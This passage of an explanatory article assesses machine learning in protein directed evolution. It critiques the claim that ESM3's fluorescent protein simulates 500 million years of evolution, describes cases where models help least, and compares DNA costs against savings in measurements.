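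A newer approach trains the language model itself on experimental rankings so that it generates good variants directly. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* (Ibarraran, Chennakesavalu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach needs fewer data points than competing methods.

### Design from scratch and the 500-million-year claim

Directed evolution needs some existing activity to improve and is unlikely to produce one that is completely absent. Generative models can supply a new starting point. Wittmann (2026), in *Advances in Machine Learning for Directed Evolution*, says that these models have transformed protein design, with results including custom antibodies and new enzymes. Directed evolution can then improve the model's design, so the two methods are often successive stages of one project.

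ESM3, a language model trained on hundreds of millions of natural proteins, designed a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative, according to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*. In the best-known claim about generative design, ESM3's developers described this as simulating 500 million years of evolution.

ESM3's developers estimated that natural fluorescent proteins take more than 500 million years to become as different as ESM3's protein is from its closest relative. They used a dated family tree of corals and their relatives to convert sequence distance into time, since the fluorescent proteins of two species tend to differ more the longer ago the species separated.

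The figure doesn't measure how many variants anyone tested, how much computation ESM3 used, or whether the protein improved. Natural selection was not maximizing the differences between fluorescent proteins, and many of those differences may have had little effect on how well the proteins glow. An engineer could make a hundred harmless changes to a fluorescent protein and get a similar number of years without improving it.

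*Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure* reports that about 17 of the 88 designs in ESM3's first round glowed measurably in the laboratory. The developers based a second round on one that was about 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins.

Converting this success rate into bits requires a baseline, and nobody knows the right one. *Advancing genetic engineering with active learning* puts the share of possible proteins that do anything useful between 1 in 10¹¹ and 1 in 10⁷⁷. Against that baseline, 17 successes in 88 represent between 34 and 253 bits of active information. Much of that information came from the natural sequences in the training data. A fairer test would start directed evolution from a natural fluorescent protein, allow it the same number of measurements, and require both methods to produce a glowing protein that differs from every known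 one by at least 42%.

### Where models help least

Models add little on smooth landscapes, where each mutation has nearly the same effect whatever the others are. Engineers can then measure mutations separately and combine the good ones. Linear regression makes the same prediction because it adds up a fixed value for each mutation. Wittmann reports that the best current models are consistently about as useful as linear regression for predicting fitness. This is compatible with Li's results, since most of Li's landscapes involve positions where mutations often interact.

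Models also add little when measurements are easy to make. *Machine learning-guided directed evolution for protein engineering* (2018) cautioned that a model may not find better variants if engineers can screen enough sequences. In *Mechanistic and Evolutionary Insights from the Reciprocal Promiscuity of Two Pyridoxal Phosphate-dependent Enzymes*, researchers removed a gene that bacteria needed and selected for mutants of another enzyme that could do its job. They tested a library of 34 million clones at once by letting the bacteria grow. The original strain took 12 or 13 days to form colonies, while the researchers could pick improved colonies after two days. A model that reduces the number of measurements would have saved them little.

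A model can also have too little data to learn from. If 1% of variants work, a plate of 96 random ones will contain about one working example. On landscapes where even fewer variants work, Li found that four rounds of model guidance from a random start did worse than a single round of training from variants chosen with prior knowledge.

Knowledge drawn from evolution is less reliable when the goal is something evolution never selected for. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* describes these models as distilling patterns of mutation and conservation from evolutionary history. They can therefore help an engineer avoid mutations that evolution has selected against, but some of those mutations may be useful in a new setting. In *A combinatorially complete epistatic fitness landscape in an enzyme active site*, the fittest variants contain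 an amino acid change that is almost absent from natural versions of the enzyme. Yang and colleagues found that standard predictors based on evolution or stability correlated only weakly with success at the unnatural reaction they studied.

Li found that predictions of protein structure improved as language models grew, but predictions of fitness generally did not. When a model trained on natural sequences outperforms directed evolution, part of its advantage comes from the earlier search by natural selection that produced those sequences.

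### Counting variants but not their cost

Measuring fewer variants does not by itself make a method more efficient. A fair comparison also includes the number of rounds and the price of DNA. Wittmann points out that directed evolution can make its variants by copying a gene with random errors, and that two short pieces of DNA, called primers, are enough for a whole campaign. Model-guided methods usually need specific sequences. At May 2026 prices, 14 long primers cost as much as 11 gene fragments of 500 DNA letters each.

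Some newer methods avoid this expense by using a model to choose the settings for a random library, such as the mix of DNA letters at each position. The variants match the sequences the model scores highly less exactly, but engineers can make and test orders of magnitude more of them.

Using fewer measurements justifies more expensive DNA only if each measurement costs enough. Suppose directed evolution needs 1,000 measurements and a model-guided method needs 400, but 180 of those 400 variants require genes that cost $50 each. The genes cost $9,000 and the model-guided method saves 600 measurements, so if other costs are equal, that method is cheaper only when a measurement costs more than $15.
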